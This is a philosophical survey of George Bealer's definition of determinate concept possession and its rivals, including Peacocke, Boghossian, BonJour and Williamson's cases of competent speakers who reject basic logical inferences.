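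Even this is too simple, because our intuitions about water depend on what we suppose about the samples on Earth. If they turned out to be of two chemical kinds, as jade is, a Twin Earth liquid of either kind would seem to be a kind of water. If no two samples shared a composition but they all looked and behaved alike, any liquid that looked and behaved the same way would seem to be water. Bealer concludes that our categorial understanding of water consists largely of such conditional knowledge. He admits that nobody can yet state this knowledge fully, but his definition doesn't require him to, because it refers to whatever verdicts a thinker could reach.

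Some concepts don't need the weaker condition. Bealer calls a proposition semantically stable if no other proposition could play the same role for any community whose situation was the same from the inside. The content of such a proposition doesn't depend on the external environment, so its only counterpart is itself. Settling that it has a true counterpart therefore settles that it is true, and the original, strong form of completeness applies. Bealer gives "and", "not", "necessarily", "set", "know", "cause" and "good" as examples of stable terms. He allows that some uses of "time", "space" and "matter" might be unstable, but he thinks philosophers can ask their central questions in general terms that are stable.

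If the concept of knowledge is semantically stable, then anyone who determinately possesses it could settle every true property-identity about knowledge that they determinately understand. If the concept depends on the environment, as the concept of water does, they might be able to settle only that some counterpart of the identity is true.

### Beeches and elms

The weaker condition admits people who should not qualify. Bealer imagines someone who knows by reflection what kind of thing beeches and elms are but, like Putnam, cannot tell them apart. This person could have all the right intuitions about Twin Earth, because those intuitions do not depend on how the two trees differ. He would satisfy correctness and the weakened form of completeness, but he plainly does not possess the two concepts determinately.

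The person who confuses the trees needs more true beliefs about them, but Bealer sees no way to specify which ones, since many different sets would do. Bealer therefore compares how learning affects different people. If the confused person kept acquiring true beliefs about the trees, he would eventually understand both concepts and so leave his deficient mode of understanding. A botanist who already understands both could go on learning without changing her mode. Bealer calls this property of determinate possession truth absorption. To include it in the definition, he adds that if p is true and a thinker could believe p, then the thinker could believe p while still understanding it in mode m.

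This wording applies to one truth at a time, and the person who confuses the trees could learn almost any single fact about elms and still confuse them. The definition excludes him only if p can be a long conjunction of truths, which nobody could believe in full with such a poor grasp of the trees.

Bealer then considers whether truth absorption makes the condition about counterparts unnecessary. He suspects it doesn't, because someone could memorize a trusted textbook without any effect on their intuitions. A student might learn everything in the book about the chemistry of water and still have no intuition about whether XYZ would be water. If no possible improvement would give the student that intuition, Bealer says, the student does not determinately possess the concept. He therefore keeps both conditions. Intuition takes priority on questions it could answer, and belief matters only on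 questions it couldn't, such as whether a particular tree is an elm.

### The full definition

In words, the final version of 1998 and 1999 defines determinateness as the mode of understanding, m, that necessarily has the following properties for every thinker and every proposition p that the thinker understands in mode m:

- **Correctness:** p is true if the thinker could settle with a priori stability that it is.
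- **Categorial completeness:** if p is a true property-identity, the thinker could settle with a priori stability that p has a true counterpart.
- **Noncategorial completeness, or truth absorption:** if p is true and the thinker could believe it, the thinker could believe it while still understanding it in mode m.

In symbols, let ◇ mean "it is possible that" and □ mean "it is necessary that". Write x ⊢ₘ p for "x settles with a priori stability that p is true, while understanding p in mode m". The three properties are then:

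- ◇(x ⊢ₘ p) → p is true
- p is true → ◇(x ⊢ₘ p has a true counterpart), for property-identities p
- p is true → ◇(x believes p in mode m), for any p that x could believe

To spell out x ⊢ₘ p, let T(l, c) mean that x seeks a theory based on intuitions about p at level l and with repertory c, while understanding p in mode m. Let A(l, c) mean that x does this and the theory affirms p. Then:

x ⊢ₘ p if and only if, for some l and c, A(l, c) and □(for all l′ ≥ l and all c′ that include c, T(l′, c′) → A(l′, c′))

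In the first two properties, an epistemic counterpart can replace x. Bealer also allows that more than one mode might have all three properties. For example, if people can know some things by direct acquaintance, a special mode of understanding may go with it. Determinateness would then be the general kind to which all such modes belong.

### The 2004 version

*The Origins of Modal Error* (Bealer 2004) restates the definition and renames determinateness "full understanding", the natural mode of understanding that is correct, a priori complete and truth absorbent. Bealer now starts from a simpler draft, in which a thinker in very good cognitive conditions has true intuitions about every test case. He says this draft has two faults that a priori stability corrects. It is "parochial" because a thinker may not yet have the concepts that would expose a misunderstanding, and too "local" because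 single intuitions can be false even in good conditions and may need correction by a theory.

The main change in 2004 is that the test propositions for completeness include all noncontingent propositions, meaning those that are necessarily true or necessarily false. In 1998 and 1999, they included only property-identities. The new definition is easier to state but more demanding. Anyone who fully understood a semantically stable noncontingent proposition could settle it by reflection if it were true, whether or not it concerned the identity of a property. In a footnote, Bealer says that readers who think this allows too much a priori knowledge, for instance about the existence of God, may restrict the test to property-identities again.

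He also guards against an unusual failure of truth absorption. Someone with a poor grasp of the concept of an elm might happen to learn truths in an order that never led him to understand it. Bealer suggests that a full possessor can reach a body of true beliefs after which no others would change her mode of understanding, while someone with a deficient understanding cannot. This resembles a priori stability, with true beliefs in place of improved cognitive conditions. But it again relies on what "would" happen, which he had tried to keep out of his definition. He could avoid this by requiring that no further true beliefs could possibly change her mode of understanding.

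The 2004 paper also explains how someone can fully understand a concept and still have false intuitions about it. Bealer recalls a student to whom it seemed that −3 was prime, and who concluded that negative integers could be prime. But it also seemed to him that a prime is divisible only by itself and one, and he noticed that −3 is the product of 3 and −1, so he inferred that negative numbers could not be prime. Then he saw that 3, which is clearly prime, is the product of −1 and −3, and concluded that the definition of a prime number must consider only natural numbers. Because the student corrected himself without help, Bealer says that he understood the concept all along and had only a temporary lapse, which Bealer calls a local misunderstanding. The diagnosis is convincing because the student recovered, but before then nobody could have told from his mistake alone whether it was a lapse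 or a lasting misunderstanding.

### The exchange with Kim, Sosa and Orlando

In *Concept Possession*, Bealer (1998) replies to early critics of the definition, including Kim, David Sosa and Orlando. Kim took the definition to imply that anyone who possesses a concept must have intuitions about how it relates to every other concept, which nobody does. Bealer says that Kim misread the condition's scope. It applies only to property-identities that the thinker already determinately understands, and requires only that the thinker, or an epistemic counterpart, could settle them after suitable improvement. A child who has never heard of Turing machines can therefore understand addition without having any intuitions about them.

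Sosa's objection involves Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the physical facts about color vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Sosa suggests that she might understand the concept of what it is like to see red in a mode that has all three of Bealer's properties, and still not understand it fully. Bealer replies that her mode lacks categorial completeness. While she remains in it, she cannot settle whether what it is like to see red is to have an experience like this, where "this" refers to the experience of seeing red.

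The reply assumes that someone in Mary's mode can understand a proposition about "this" experience before having the experience. If nobody in that mode could understand it, completeness would not require anyone in that mode to settle it. Bealer does not need this thinker to be Mary, because completeness has to hold for every possible thinker in a mode. It would fail if even one thinker in Mary's mode understood the proposition but could not settle it.

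All three critics asked why the definition mentions intuition when it could refer only to belief. On such a definition, someone would determinately possess a concept if their beliefs about it became stable and true under improved conditions. This version would appeal to people who do not recognize intellectual seemings in themselves. Berker, in *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, raises a related doubt about whether we have intuitions, in Bealer's sense, about ordinary concepts such as "fireman" and "tractor".

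Bealer answers that a definition in terms of belief would need the same devices as his own to avoid counterexamples. Even if it succeeded, his own definition could also be correct, since one notion can have two correct analyses. But he prefers his because he thinks that, on many questions, people form beliefs on the basis of intuitions. His example is of students who have never studied logic considering the sentence "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven". The sentence is false on one reading, because there could have been fewer planets, and true on another, because the number that is in fact the number of planets could not have been smaller than seven. The students have no view about this beforehand. The good ones see both readings after some thought, and they form a belief only then.

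The example is persuasive about the order of events, but it may not convince someone who thinks the students simply acquire an inclination to believe. The memorized textbook is a better reason to keep intuition in the definition. Someone can hold stable, true beliefs on a teacher's authority without understanding them, so a definition in terms of belief would have to exclude beliefs acquired this way. The obvious way to do this is to count only beliefs that result from thinking about the question for oneself. The two definitions would then be similar, since Bealer already relies on the thinker's best theory and not on each separate intuition. They would still differ in what they could explain, since a definition that mentioned only beliefs would not explain why intuitions in particular are tied to the truth.

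## Other accounts of how understanding could yield knowledge

Several philosophers agree with Bealer that some knowledge is a priori but explain it differently. Sinan Dogramaci, in *Apriority*, sorts the main explanations into intuition-based and meaning-based views. On intuition-based views, intuitions justify a priori beliefs much as perceptual experiences justify beliefs about our surroundings. Meaning-based views hold that understanding certain words or concepts requires being disposed to reason with them in certain ways, and try to derive a priori justification from that requirement. Dogramaci calls Bealer's theory a hybrid because it relies on both intuitions and understanding.

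### Peacocke's possession conditions

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke holds that there is nothing more to the nature of a concept than a correct account of grasping it determines. In his review *Unpacking a dog*, in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor notes that this principle has a trivial reading, on which the concept of a dog is simply the one people have when they have the concept of a dog. Peacocke wants an informative condition for each concept. His standard example is "and". To possess this concept, a thinker must find inferences of three forms compelling:

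- from A, together with B, to "A and B"
- from "A and B" to A
- from "A and B" to B

For example, someone who learns that Mary ate the apple and the pear must find it compelling to infer that she ate the apple. Peacocke adds that the thinker must find these inferences "primitively" compelling. Paul Boghossian explains in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020) that this means she finds them compelling on their own, without deriving them from other principles or treating their correctness as depending on anything else. She must also find them compelling because of their form, whatever A and B are about. Nothing else is required, so a child can possess the concept of conjunction without knowing de Morgan's laws.

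The link to truth comes from a further claim, that a concept refers to whatever makes the required inferences preserve truth. Suppose that a speaker uses an unfamiliar symbol, •, and makes exactly these three kinds of inference with it. We can then work out when "A • B" is true:

| A | B | A • B | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Otherwise the step from A and B to "A • B" would lead from truths to a falsehood |
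| true | false | false | Otherwise the step from "A • B" to B would do so |
| false | true | false | Otherwise the step from "A • B" to A would do so |
| false | false | false | Otherwise both of these last steps would do so |

This is the truth table for "and". The link to truth is necessary because a concept for which these inferences failed would be a different concept. Ralph Wedgwood stresses in his review, *Christopher Peacocke's The Realm of Reason* (2007), that Peacocke rejects the idea that meaning makes logical truths true and does not regard a priori truths as trivial.

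Some sets of rules do not fix any meaning. In 1960, Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules let a speaker infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Together, the rules let a speaker infer any sentence from any other. If A is true and B is false, the first rule preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second only if it is false. Many philosophers concluded that "tonk" is meaningless. Meaning-based theorists then have to explain why only inferences that preserve truth can give a word its meaning. According to Dogramaci, they can say that people who learn a word implicitly stipulate that it stands for whatever makes its inferences preserve truth. Nothing could satisfy this stipulation for "tonk". Paul Horwich replies that stipulating that something is true cannot explain how we understand it.

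Peacocke's account of "and" explains more than Bealer's. Bealer's definition requires that a full possessor's stable verdicts be true but does not show how they come to be true. Peacocke's account derives their truth from particular steps of reasoning.

Bealer objects that analyses like Peacocke's "do not promise generality". They explain what it is to understand a single concept, such as conjunction, or a family, such as concepts of medium-sized things we can perceive, but not what it is to understand an arbitrary concept. Peacocke does offer a general framework, as Ludwig notes in his review of *A Study of Concepts*, but someone still has to fill it in for each concept. This is much harder for knowledge than for "and", whose basic rules are familiar, because nobody has found an agreed set of rules from which it follows that the driver who mistakes poodles for sheep lacks knowledge. Bealer's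 definition applies to knowledge without such a list. But it is harder to use, since it refers to verdicts a thinker might reach only in conditions no human has ever been in, whereas we can ask a speaker about Mary and the apple today.

Peacocke's conditions also leave little room for partial grasp. Suppose that possessing the concept of arthritis requires finding it compelling that nothing in the thigh is arthritis. Burge's patient would then lack the concept, although he seems to have many true beliefs about arthritis. Peacocke could say that his conditions describe only full mastery, and that people can have beliefs involving a concept they have not fully mastered. This would bring him close to Bealer's distinction. *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (Verdejo 2018) draws the more radical conclusion that full understanding is not part of what it is to possess a concept.

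*Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* raises another difficulty: how to separate the inferences that make up a concept from those that depend on factual beliefs. In the arthritis case, the doctor finds it obvious that arthritis cannot occur in the thigh, but this does not show whether the doctor learned it as part of the concept or as a fact about a disease. Bealer's definition does not need this distinction, because it tests a whole mode of understanding instead of listing the inferences that belong to it.

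### Is a guarantee of truth enough?

Peacocke thinks a necessary link to truth also explains why a priori beliefs are knowledge. In *The Realm of Reason* (2004), he writes that when the nature of a thought guarantees that a way of reaching it leads to the truth, "it is hard to see what more could be required for knowledge".

Dogramaci raises two problems for this explanation and thinks both also apply to Bealer. One concerns a brain in a vat that has the same experiences as an ordinary person. Its beliefs about its surroundings seem justified, although almost all of them are false. If a guarantee of truth explains a priori justification, something else apparently has to explain perceptual justification, and a single explanation for both would be better.

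Bealer has a better answer here than Peacocke. He classes the perception of physical objects as a nonbasic source, so it need not be reliable. The brain's experiences could support the same theory as anyone else's, so its beliefs could be justified even though they are false. Bealer still treats basic and nonbasic sources differently, but his reason for doing so does not depend on the difference between experience and reason.

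Dogramaci's other problem comes from Boghossian, who imagines a concept "flurg". To understand it fully, a person must infer directly from the axioms of arithmetic that some numbers are flurg, and then infer Fermat's Last Theorem from that. These inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, since the theorem is true, so one cannot dismiss "flurg" as easily as "tonk". Yet nobody would be justified in believing the theorem by making these two inferences.

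Peacocke would have to deny that there is any such concept, or explain why a guarantee of truth doesn't help in this case. The objection is less of a problem for Bealer, because his definition does not treat an inference as justified just because understanding requires it. If someone leaped to the theorem without it seeming true to them, they would have no intuition to support it.

### Boghossian's early account

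In early work published between 1996 and 2003, Boghossian tried to explain a priori justification without appealing to intuitions, which he found obscure at the time. He argued that some propositions are "epistemically analytic", meaning that a person can be justified in believing them just by understanding them. He distinguished this from the older idea that some propositions are true because of meaning alone. For example, facts about squares make "All squares are four-sided" true, but understanding it may be all the justification anyone needs to believe it.

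Boghossian applied this idea to reasoning. He asked when a person who infers a conclusion from justified beliefs is justified in believing the conclusion. Crispin Wright (2023) recounts in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* that Boghossian rejected two simple answers. It isn't enough for the inference to be valid, since it might be valid for reasons far beyond the person's grasp. But requiring the person to know that the premises support the conclusion is too demanding, because young children reason well without having the concept of a good reason. Boghossian borrowed a term from Wittgenstein to say that children reason "blindly", and he wanted to know why this can be acceptable.

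In 2001, Boghossian argued that some blind reasoning is blameless because the thinker has no alternative. For example, nobody can ask whether it is reliable to infer B from "if A then B" and A without the concept of "if", and having that concept already requires a disposition to make the inference. But as he recognized in 2003, the same argument would excuse the unwarranted inferences that the concept "flurg" requires.

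Boghossian's solution was that responsible thinkers hedge when they can. Someone who doubts that gravity exists can still reason about what it would be like if it did. Similarly, a thinker could replace "flurg" with a cautious version of the concept, by supposing that there is a property that makes the inferences valid and reasoning under that supposition, instead of making the inferences outright. But nobody can hedge the concept of "if" this way, because reasoning under a supposition already requires conditional thought. He concluded that blind inference is blameless only for "if" and perhaps a few other basic logical concepts.

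Wright points out that being blameless is less than having evidence. Even if a person did nothing wrong in making an inference, we still need to explain how it passes on the support that the premises had. Dogramaci adds that understanding "if" requires a general competence but not correct inference every time, since people who understand the word sometimes reason badly with it. So even if it is responsible to have the competence, it does not follow that every use of it is responsible. He compares this with a hunting license. An excess of animals may be a good reason to issue the license, but it is no reason to kill another animal once the hunters have thinned the herd.

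Unlike Bealer and Peacocke, Boghossian did not explain justification by a necessary link to truth, because he concluded from the example of "flurg" that such a link was not enough. His account is also much narrower than Bealer's and covers only a few concepts. But it addresses a problem that intuition alone does not solve, which is how a person becomes justified in moving from premises to a conclusion. An intuition that a form of argument is valid only gives the person one more thing to believe. Lewis Carroll had raised a similar worry in 1895.

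Like Bealer, Boghossian distinguishes full from partial understanding. He says that a priori knowledge requires the mastery that experts have, though he does not deny that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis in some sense. The patient's partial understanding would therefore not justify his beliefs about arthritis a priori.

### Boghossian's turn to intuition

In *Debating the A Priori* (2020), written with Timothy Williamson, Boghossian says he has changed his mind. He still thinks that understanding can justify beliefs on its own, but he now distinguishes two ways it might do so. On a constitutive account, a disposition to accept a proposition is part of understanding it, as Peacocke says about "and". On a basis account, understanding a proposition gives the thinker grounds for accepting it, but accepting it is not part of understanding it. For example, quadrilaterals are usually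 defined by their four sides, without mention of interior angles, but someone who grasps the definition can work out that they have four interior angles. Boghossian also defends both accounts against Williamson's objection that experts can understand a proposition and still reject it.

Boghossian changed his mind partly because people do not always reach a priori knowledge by inference. In cases like that of the driver and the sheep, it just strikes us that the person lacks knowledge. We do not infer this from a definition, since the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief implies that the person does know. A mere inclination to judge something is not normally a reason to believe it either. Boghossian concludes that understanding must justify the judgment by producing an intuition. His view of such cases is now close to Bealer's.

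Someone who doubts that there are such intuitions might say that we are applying a better theory of knowledge that we hold without realizing it. Boghossian asks why we would trust this hidden theory over one that philosophers had worked out explicitly. Many people expect a bomb dropped from a moving plane to fall straight down, but when they learn physics, they give up that expectation rather than reject the physics. This comparison is weaker if grasping the concept of knowledge consists in holding the hidden theory. Someone can be wrong about how bombs fall and still understand the concept of a bomb, but if the hidden theory were mistaken, we might misunderstand the concept of knowledge.

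Boghossian's other reason goes further, because it separates some intuitions from understanding altogether. *Intuitions and the Understanding* (Boghossian 2016) uses the example that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. Someone could have the concept of red without the concept of green, so this knowledge cannot be part of grasping the concept of red. The same goes for green. Having both concepts seems to be no more than having each of them, so some further insight is apparently necessary.

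He makes a similar argument about moral concepts and concepts of rationality. If a person's concept of wrongness included a view about which acts are wrong, we could always sensibly ask whether that concept was correct. No comparable question arises about a concept of a square that includes having four sides.

Bealer can resist the argument about color. His "chromic" example illustrates that understanding one concept can depend on intuitions that require another concept. His 2004 definition would also require anyone who fully possesses the concepts to be able to settle the question about red and green. Boghossian could reply that this merely counts the extra insight as part of understanding. They therefore disagree more about whether understanding explains the insight than about whether people need it.

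If understanding does not explain why some intuitions are reliable, something else must. Boghossian suggests evolution. Our ancestors would have benefited from being able to think about what follows from what, and then from doing so fairly reliably. He offers this only to show that a scientific explanation is possible. The explanation is fairly plausible for intuitions about simple logic, but much less so for intuitions about unusual cases involving knowledge or water on another planet. It would also make the link between intuitions and truth contingent, so it faces Bealer's argument about the species with false intuitions but equally successful behavior.

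Boghossian does not think that justification depends on this explanation. He holds that if something seems true to a person, that is already some reason to believe it, and a strong reason if it seems obviously true. This implies that Burge's patient could have some justification for a false belief that arises from his partial grasp, if the belief seems obviously true to him. The doctor's correction would then defeat that justification. Bealer's account adds that the patient's intuition was wrong because he misunderstood the concept.

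### BonJour's rational insight

Laurence BonJour had already argued in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) that a priori knowledge requires more than understanding, and Boghossian was for years one of his critics. BonJour holds that we have rational insight into the nature of reality, and that nothing simpler explains this insight. On his view, a person has to understand the proposition that nothing can be red and green all over before she can see that it must be true, but her justification comes from that insight. He rejects both Quine's denial that there is any a priori justification and the view that knowledge of meaning or a grasp of concepts can explain such justification.

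BonJour requires an insight into necessity. Robert Audi, whose theory is otherwise very similar, requires only that a person be able to see that a proposition is true or likely to be true. *Necessity and Rational Insight* (2003) defends BonJour, arguing that the cases that seem to favor Audi do not. But BonJour's requirement is open to Casullo's objection that some mathematicians have no view about whether what they know is necessary.

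BonJour's link between insight and truth is necessary in the sense that a genuine insight cannot be into something false. But he allows that people can seem to have an insight when they do not. Kant, for example, is often said to have found it evident that physical space must be Euclidean, a claim physicists later rejected. A thinker can rely only on the apparent insight, and BonJour has no account of understanding that would guarantee that apparent insights are true, even in ideal conditions.

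Morlock's *The rationalist's dilemma* (2006) objects that BonJour never substantially explains what rational insights are. BonJour replies that we do not give up the notion of consciousness just because nobody can explain it. This is a fair reply for people who notice such insights in themselves, as nearly everyone notices being conscious, but it will not persuade Williamson, who finds only an inclination to believe.

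BonJour also says less than Bealer about partial understanding. He can say that Burge's patient does not understand the concept of arthritis well enough to have a genuine insight about it, but he gives no test for distinguishing such a person from someone who fully understands a proposition and is mistaken about whether it must be true. Bealer's definition distinguishes them, at least in principle, because only the person who fully understands the proposition could correct the mistake without changing his mode of understanding.

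BonJour has an advantage on unanswerable questions, however. Even if no possible thinker could settle the continuum hypothesis, BonJour, unlike Bealer, can say that mathematicians fully understand the concept of a set and only lack an insight into that question.

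## Competent speakers who reject what understanding is said to require

On Peacocke's account, anyone who fully understands "and" must find it compelling to infer A from "A and B". Timothy Williamson denies this in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), arguing that understanding a sentence or an inference never requires accepting it, however simple or basic it is. Someone can always reject it on theoretical grounds and remain a competent speaker. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* quotes his view that, "to a first approximation", competence with concepts gives philosophers no knowledge.

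### Peter and Stephen

*Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of course notes on Williamson's argument, separates three claims about a sentence: that everyone who understands it assents to it, that they all know it, and that they are all justified in believing it. Williamson thinks all three are false of every sentence. He starts with the claim about assent, and one of his test sentences is "Every vixen is a vixen".

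Williamson imagines a man called Peter who thinks the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen" is false. Peter holds that "every F is G" is true only if there is at least one F, which is how many traditional logicians understood such sentences. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. That would mean there are no vixens, so by Peter's logic the sentence is false.

Stephen has ordinary beliefs about foxes, but he also has a theory of vagueness. Suppose some distant ancestor of today's foxes is a borderline case of a vixen. Stephen thinks "this animal is a vixen" is then neither true nor false. He also thinks a conditional has no truth value when neither half has one, as in one standard three-valued logic. He therefore thinks "if this animal is a vixen, then it is a vixen" is neither true nor false, and he will not assent to a generalization that covers it.

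Most logicians would say that both men are wrong, but that does not mean they misunderstand the sentence. The only word they could plausibly misunderstand is "every". Yet Williamson imagines that both have published articles on the logic of "every" and insist that they are using it in its ordinary English sense. Having a false theory about what a word means does not by itself change what one means by it. Williamson describes the two as competent speakers who are "a bit odd in some of their views". Some real epistemologists similarly deny that a person who knows something must also believe it. Williamson points out, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, that nobody plausibly accuses them of failing to understand "know" or "believe".

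Williamson makes a similar point about "Every vixen is a female fox". A man might think that young male foxes are vixens, and his friends could truly report that he thinks some vixens are male. This example is less troubling for Bealer, because the report shows only that the man has the concept at least nominally. Bealer would say that he misunderstands it, as Burge's patient misunderstands the concept of arthritis. Peter and Stephen are harder to dismiss, because their views don't conflict with any dictionary definition.

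### McGee's election

Vann McGee, a distinguished logician, published an actual example of such dissent in 1985. He rejected modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer B from "if A then B" and A. His counterexample concerns the 1980 American presidential election. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had read the polls could reason as follows:

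1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

Both premises were reasonable, but the conclusion was not, since Carter was the likely winner if Reagan lost. For example, a reader who gave Reagan a 90% chance, Carter 9% and Anderson 1% would be certain of the first premise and 91% confident of the second, and so 91% confident of both together. But Anderson would win in only one in ten of the cases in which Reagan lost, so she would be only about 10% confident of the conclusion.

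Williamson notes that McGee's speakers are confident of the two premises together. People can be fairly sure of each premise in a valid argument and less sure of the conclusion, because small doubts add up. But these speakers' doubts about the premises are far too small to explain their doubt about the conclusion.

Williamson can use McGee's example whether or not McGee is right. If he is, some instances of modus ponens are bad, so understanding "if" cannot require accepting all of them. Most logicians think he is wrong, but in that case someone who plainly understands "if" has rejected a valid rule. However, the example contains one "if" sentence inside another, so a defender of Boghossian's early account could require speakers to accept only simpler instances, such as inferring that the match is off from "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining". McGee's example gives no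 reason to reject those, so Williamson has to rely on imaginary speakers for his more general conclusion.

### Dispositions, knowledge and rules

Understanding may require only a disposition to assent, which a speaker can keep even when a theory he holds stops him from assenting, just as a handcuffed prisoner can still be disposed to hit out. But if nothing would induce Peter to assent, he does not seem to have the disposition as a person. A defender could instead attribute it to some unconscious part of his reasoning, but Williamson thinks this makes doubtful assumptions about how people reason. Even if those assumptions were true, they would probably be contingent facts about our species, whereas the link between understanding and assent is supposed to be necessary.

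If Peter does not believe that every vixen is a vixen, he does not know it either. A defender could accept this and claim only that people who know it in the normal way know it solely by understanding it. Williamson replies that if "understanding" means what Peter shares with everyone else, it is not enough for knowledge, since Peter understands the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen" without knowing that it is true. If understanding also includes each person's logical abilities, the sentence is no longer special, because whenever we know a sentence to be true, we know it by understanding it and applying whatever abilities it requires.

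Boghossian replies that understanding can give someone a justification that they are unable to use. In his example, a person in New York has an excellent view of a fox but ignores this good evidence because he believes that the city has no foxes, only a local breed of dog that looks like them. An expert's theory could similarly make her ignore the justification that her understanding provides. This is a good reply as long as the proposition still has some appeal for her. Williamson thinks that it could lose all appeal, in which case the justification would be inaccessible to her, not just overlooked.

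Wright thinks both sides tied understanding too closely to assent. On his view, grasping a concept means knowing what its correct use involves, and one can know this without being disposed to use it. For example, a decent person can know exactly how bigots apply "Boche", an old slur for Germans, and what they infer from it, but refuse to do the same. Wright adds that speakers should follow the rules of their language unless they have a reason not to, such as a moral objection to a slur or a logical objection like McGee's.

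If Wright is correct, Williamson's cases do not show that words lack defining rules. But Wright's notion of understanding is not tied to truth. In his own example, the rules for "Boche" lead from truths about people's nationality to falsehoods about their character. Boghossian suggested to Wright in conversation that the basic words of logic might need a tighter connection between understanding and use than other words do.

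### Vanna

Boghossian, following Peacocke, requires only that a speaker find certain inferences compelling when she considers them on their own. She can find them compelling and still reject them because of a theory. Similarly, Bealer notes that the axioms of naive set theory, an early theory of sets that leads to contradictions, can seem true to someone who does not believe them. An expert with theoretical objections to a rule is therefore not by itself a counterexample to Boghossian's requirement.

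Earlier in the debate, the expert was a deviant logician called Simon, whom *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* dismisses as an unintelligible counterexample. *Reply to Boghossian on the A Priori and the Analytic* defends the possibility of a thinker who is competent with "and" but refuses to treat conjunction elimination (the inference from "A and B" to A) as logically valid. In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) names the expert Vanna and describes how her view develops.

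At first, Vanna understands why people infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear", and she finds it hard to see how the inference could fail. She later becomes convinced that it fails in some remote subject, such as quantum mechanics. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics gives us reason to abandon another basic law of logic, that "A, and either B or C" is equivalent to "either A and B, or A and C".

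Over the years, rejecting the inference becomes second nature to Vanna, and she forgets her original reasons. When she thinks about Mary, the apple and the pear, she feels no temptation to conclude that Mary ate the apple. She supposes that other people draw the conclusion only because society has trained them to.

Boghossian lets Williamson stipulate all this, but not that Vanna still fully understands "and", because that is the question at issue. If she really sees nothing plausible in the inference, she may now be using the word for a closely related concept. Williamson has complained that this suggestion is empty unless Boghossian says which concept it is. Boghossian answers that it can be specified by the inferences Vanna does make, some of which we make too. He compares the word "simultaneous", which used to stand for a relation between two events but in Einstein's special theory of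 relativity stands for a relation between two events and a frame of reference. Williamson likes to say that "the last thing" his expert needs "is a language lesson", but Boghossian points out that it is no insult to Einstein to say that he changed the concept.

Boghossian also proposes a test. If Vanna's theories are not what makes us think she understands "and", we should be able to replace her with someone who has no theories. One such person is a child who is learning the word and never sees any reason to think that Mary ate the apple. We would not say that this child had mastered "and". Wittgenstein similarly points out that we do not credit a pupil with understanding a series of numbers until he can continue it correctly in simple cases.

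Williamson answers that Vanna is very different from the child. She remembers accepting the inference and what it was like to find it compelling. She can imagine how it strikes other people, expects them to accept it, and can explain to them where she thinks they go wrong. She feels like someone who has stopped committing a common fallacy or has overcome the prejudices of a bigoted community. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (Boghossian and Williamson 2020), Williamson adds the example of someone learning mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake.

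These abilities are good evidence that Vanna has not simply forgotten our concept, but they do not show that she is using it when she rejects the inference. A physicist can remember the older concept of simultaneity and predict what people who use it will say, while using the newer one herself. The mathematics example does show that people can lose a basic inclination and keep their understanding. But the student loses an inclination to make mistakes, which was never part of understanding the subject, while Vanna has lost an inclination that most of us think is correct. She thinks that she is just like the student, and she could not learn otherwise from how she feels.

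Boghossian has another doubt about the story, because he thinks inclinations to believe something usually disappear once a person is convinced that it is false. If so, what Vanna retains in the early years is probably an intuition, which keeps presenting the inference as correct, rather than an inclination. This would bring his account of understanding still closer to Bealer's. Williamson, who finds only inclinations in himself, suspects that other people would not find such an intuition in themselves either.

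Paolo Casalegno gives a counterexample that involves no theories, in which a woman has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences. She can still look at a scene and say "The box is red and the book is blue" when it is true. Casalegno thinks we would naturally take her to mean what we mean by "and". Boghossian replies that she might possess the concept without having full mastery of it, and that it is hard to see how the example would work for "if". He also notes that the example replaces one required ability with another, since the woman counts as understanding "and" only because she can describe what she sees. Bealer has a simpler answer, which is that her disability limits her cognitive conditions, and his definition depends on what she could conclude if those conditions improved.

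### Testing the cases against Bealer

Bealer's definition depends on what a thinker could settle with a priori stability, not on what she now assents to. A verdict is stable in this sense if no further improvement in her mind or her stock of concepts would change it. Peter's present opinion therefore proves little. His conspiracy theory about foxes is irrelevant because only a priori theories count, but his view that "every F is G" is false when there are no Fs still matters. He could test that view against other cases, such as a sign that reads "Every trespasser will be prosecuted". If the sign keeps everyone out, it does not seem to have been false. If enough such cases would persuade Peter under good conditions, Bealer can say that he understood "every" all along.

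The same applies to Stephen, and the definition does not guarantee that he is the one who would change his mind. The best a priori theory of vagueness might support his view, in which case his critics would have a false view of a concept they understood.

McGee used a concrete case against a general principle, a method that Bealer recommends. In *The Origins of Modal Error*, Bealer says that intuitions about concrete cases are typically much more reliable than intuitions about general principles, just as it is safer to trust an observation of where a pointer stands on a dial than one that depends on a lot of theory. He thinks that philosophers from Parmenides to A. J. Ayer went wrong by building systems on a few general principles they found compelling. Bealer therefore has no reason to doubt that McGee understands "if", even if a better theory would eventually explain the case and save the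 principle.

A counterexample to Bealer would have to be someone who fully understands a concept but has a false view of it that no improvement could change. Suppose that Vanna became far more intelligent and attentive, acquired every relevant concept, and still saw no reason to infer that Mary ate the apple. Bealer would conclude that she did not fully understand our concept of "and". To refute him, a critic would need evidence of full understanding that did not depend on her verdicts. Williamson's evidence is of the right kind, because it concerns her training, her fluency and her intention to use the word as others do. But Burge's patient also has most of these, and he misunderstands the concept of arthritis. Bealer can therefore say that training, fluency and intention are not enough to show determinate possession.

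Another sort of counterexample would be someone who fully understood a question about a concept but could never settle it, however much her mind improved. Bealer would again deny that she fully understood, as he does for the concept of a set.

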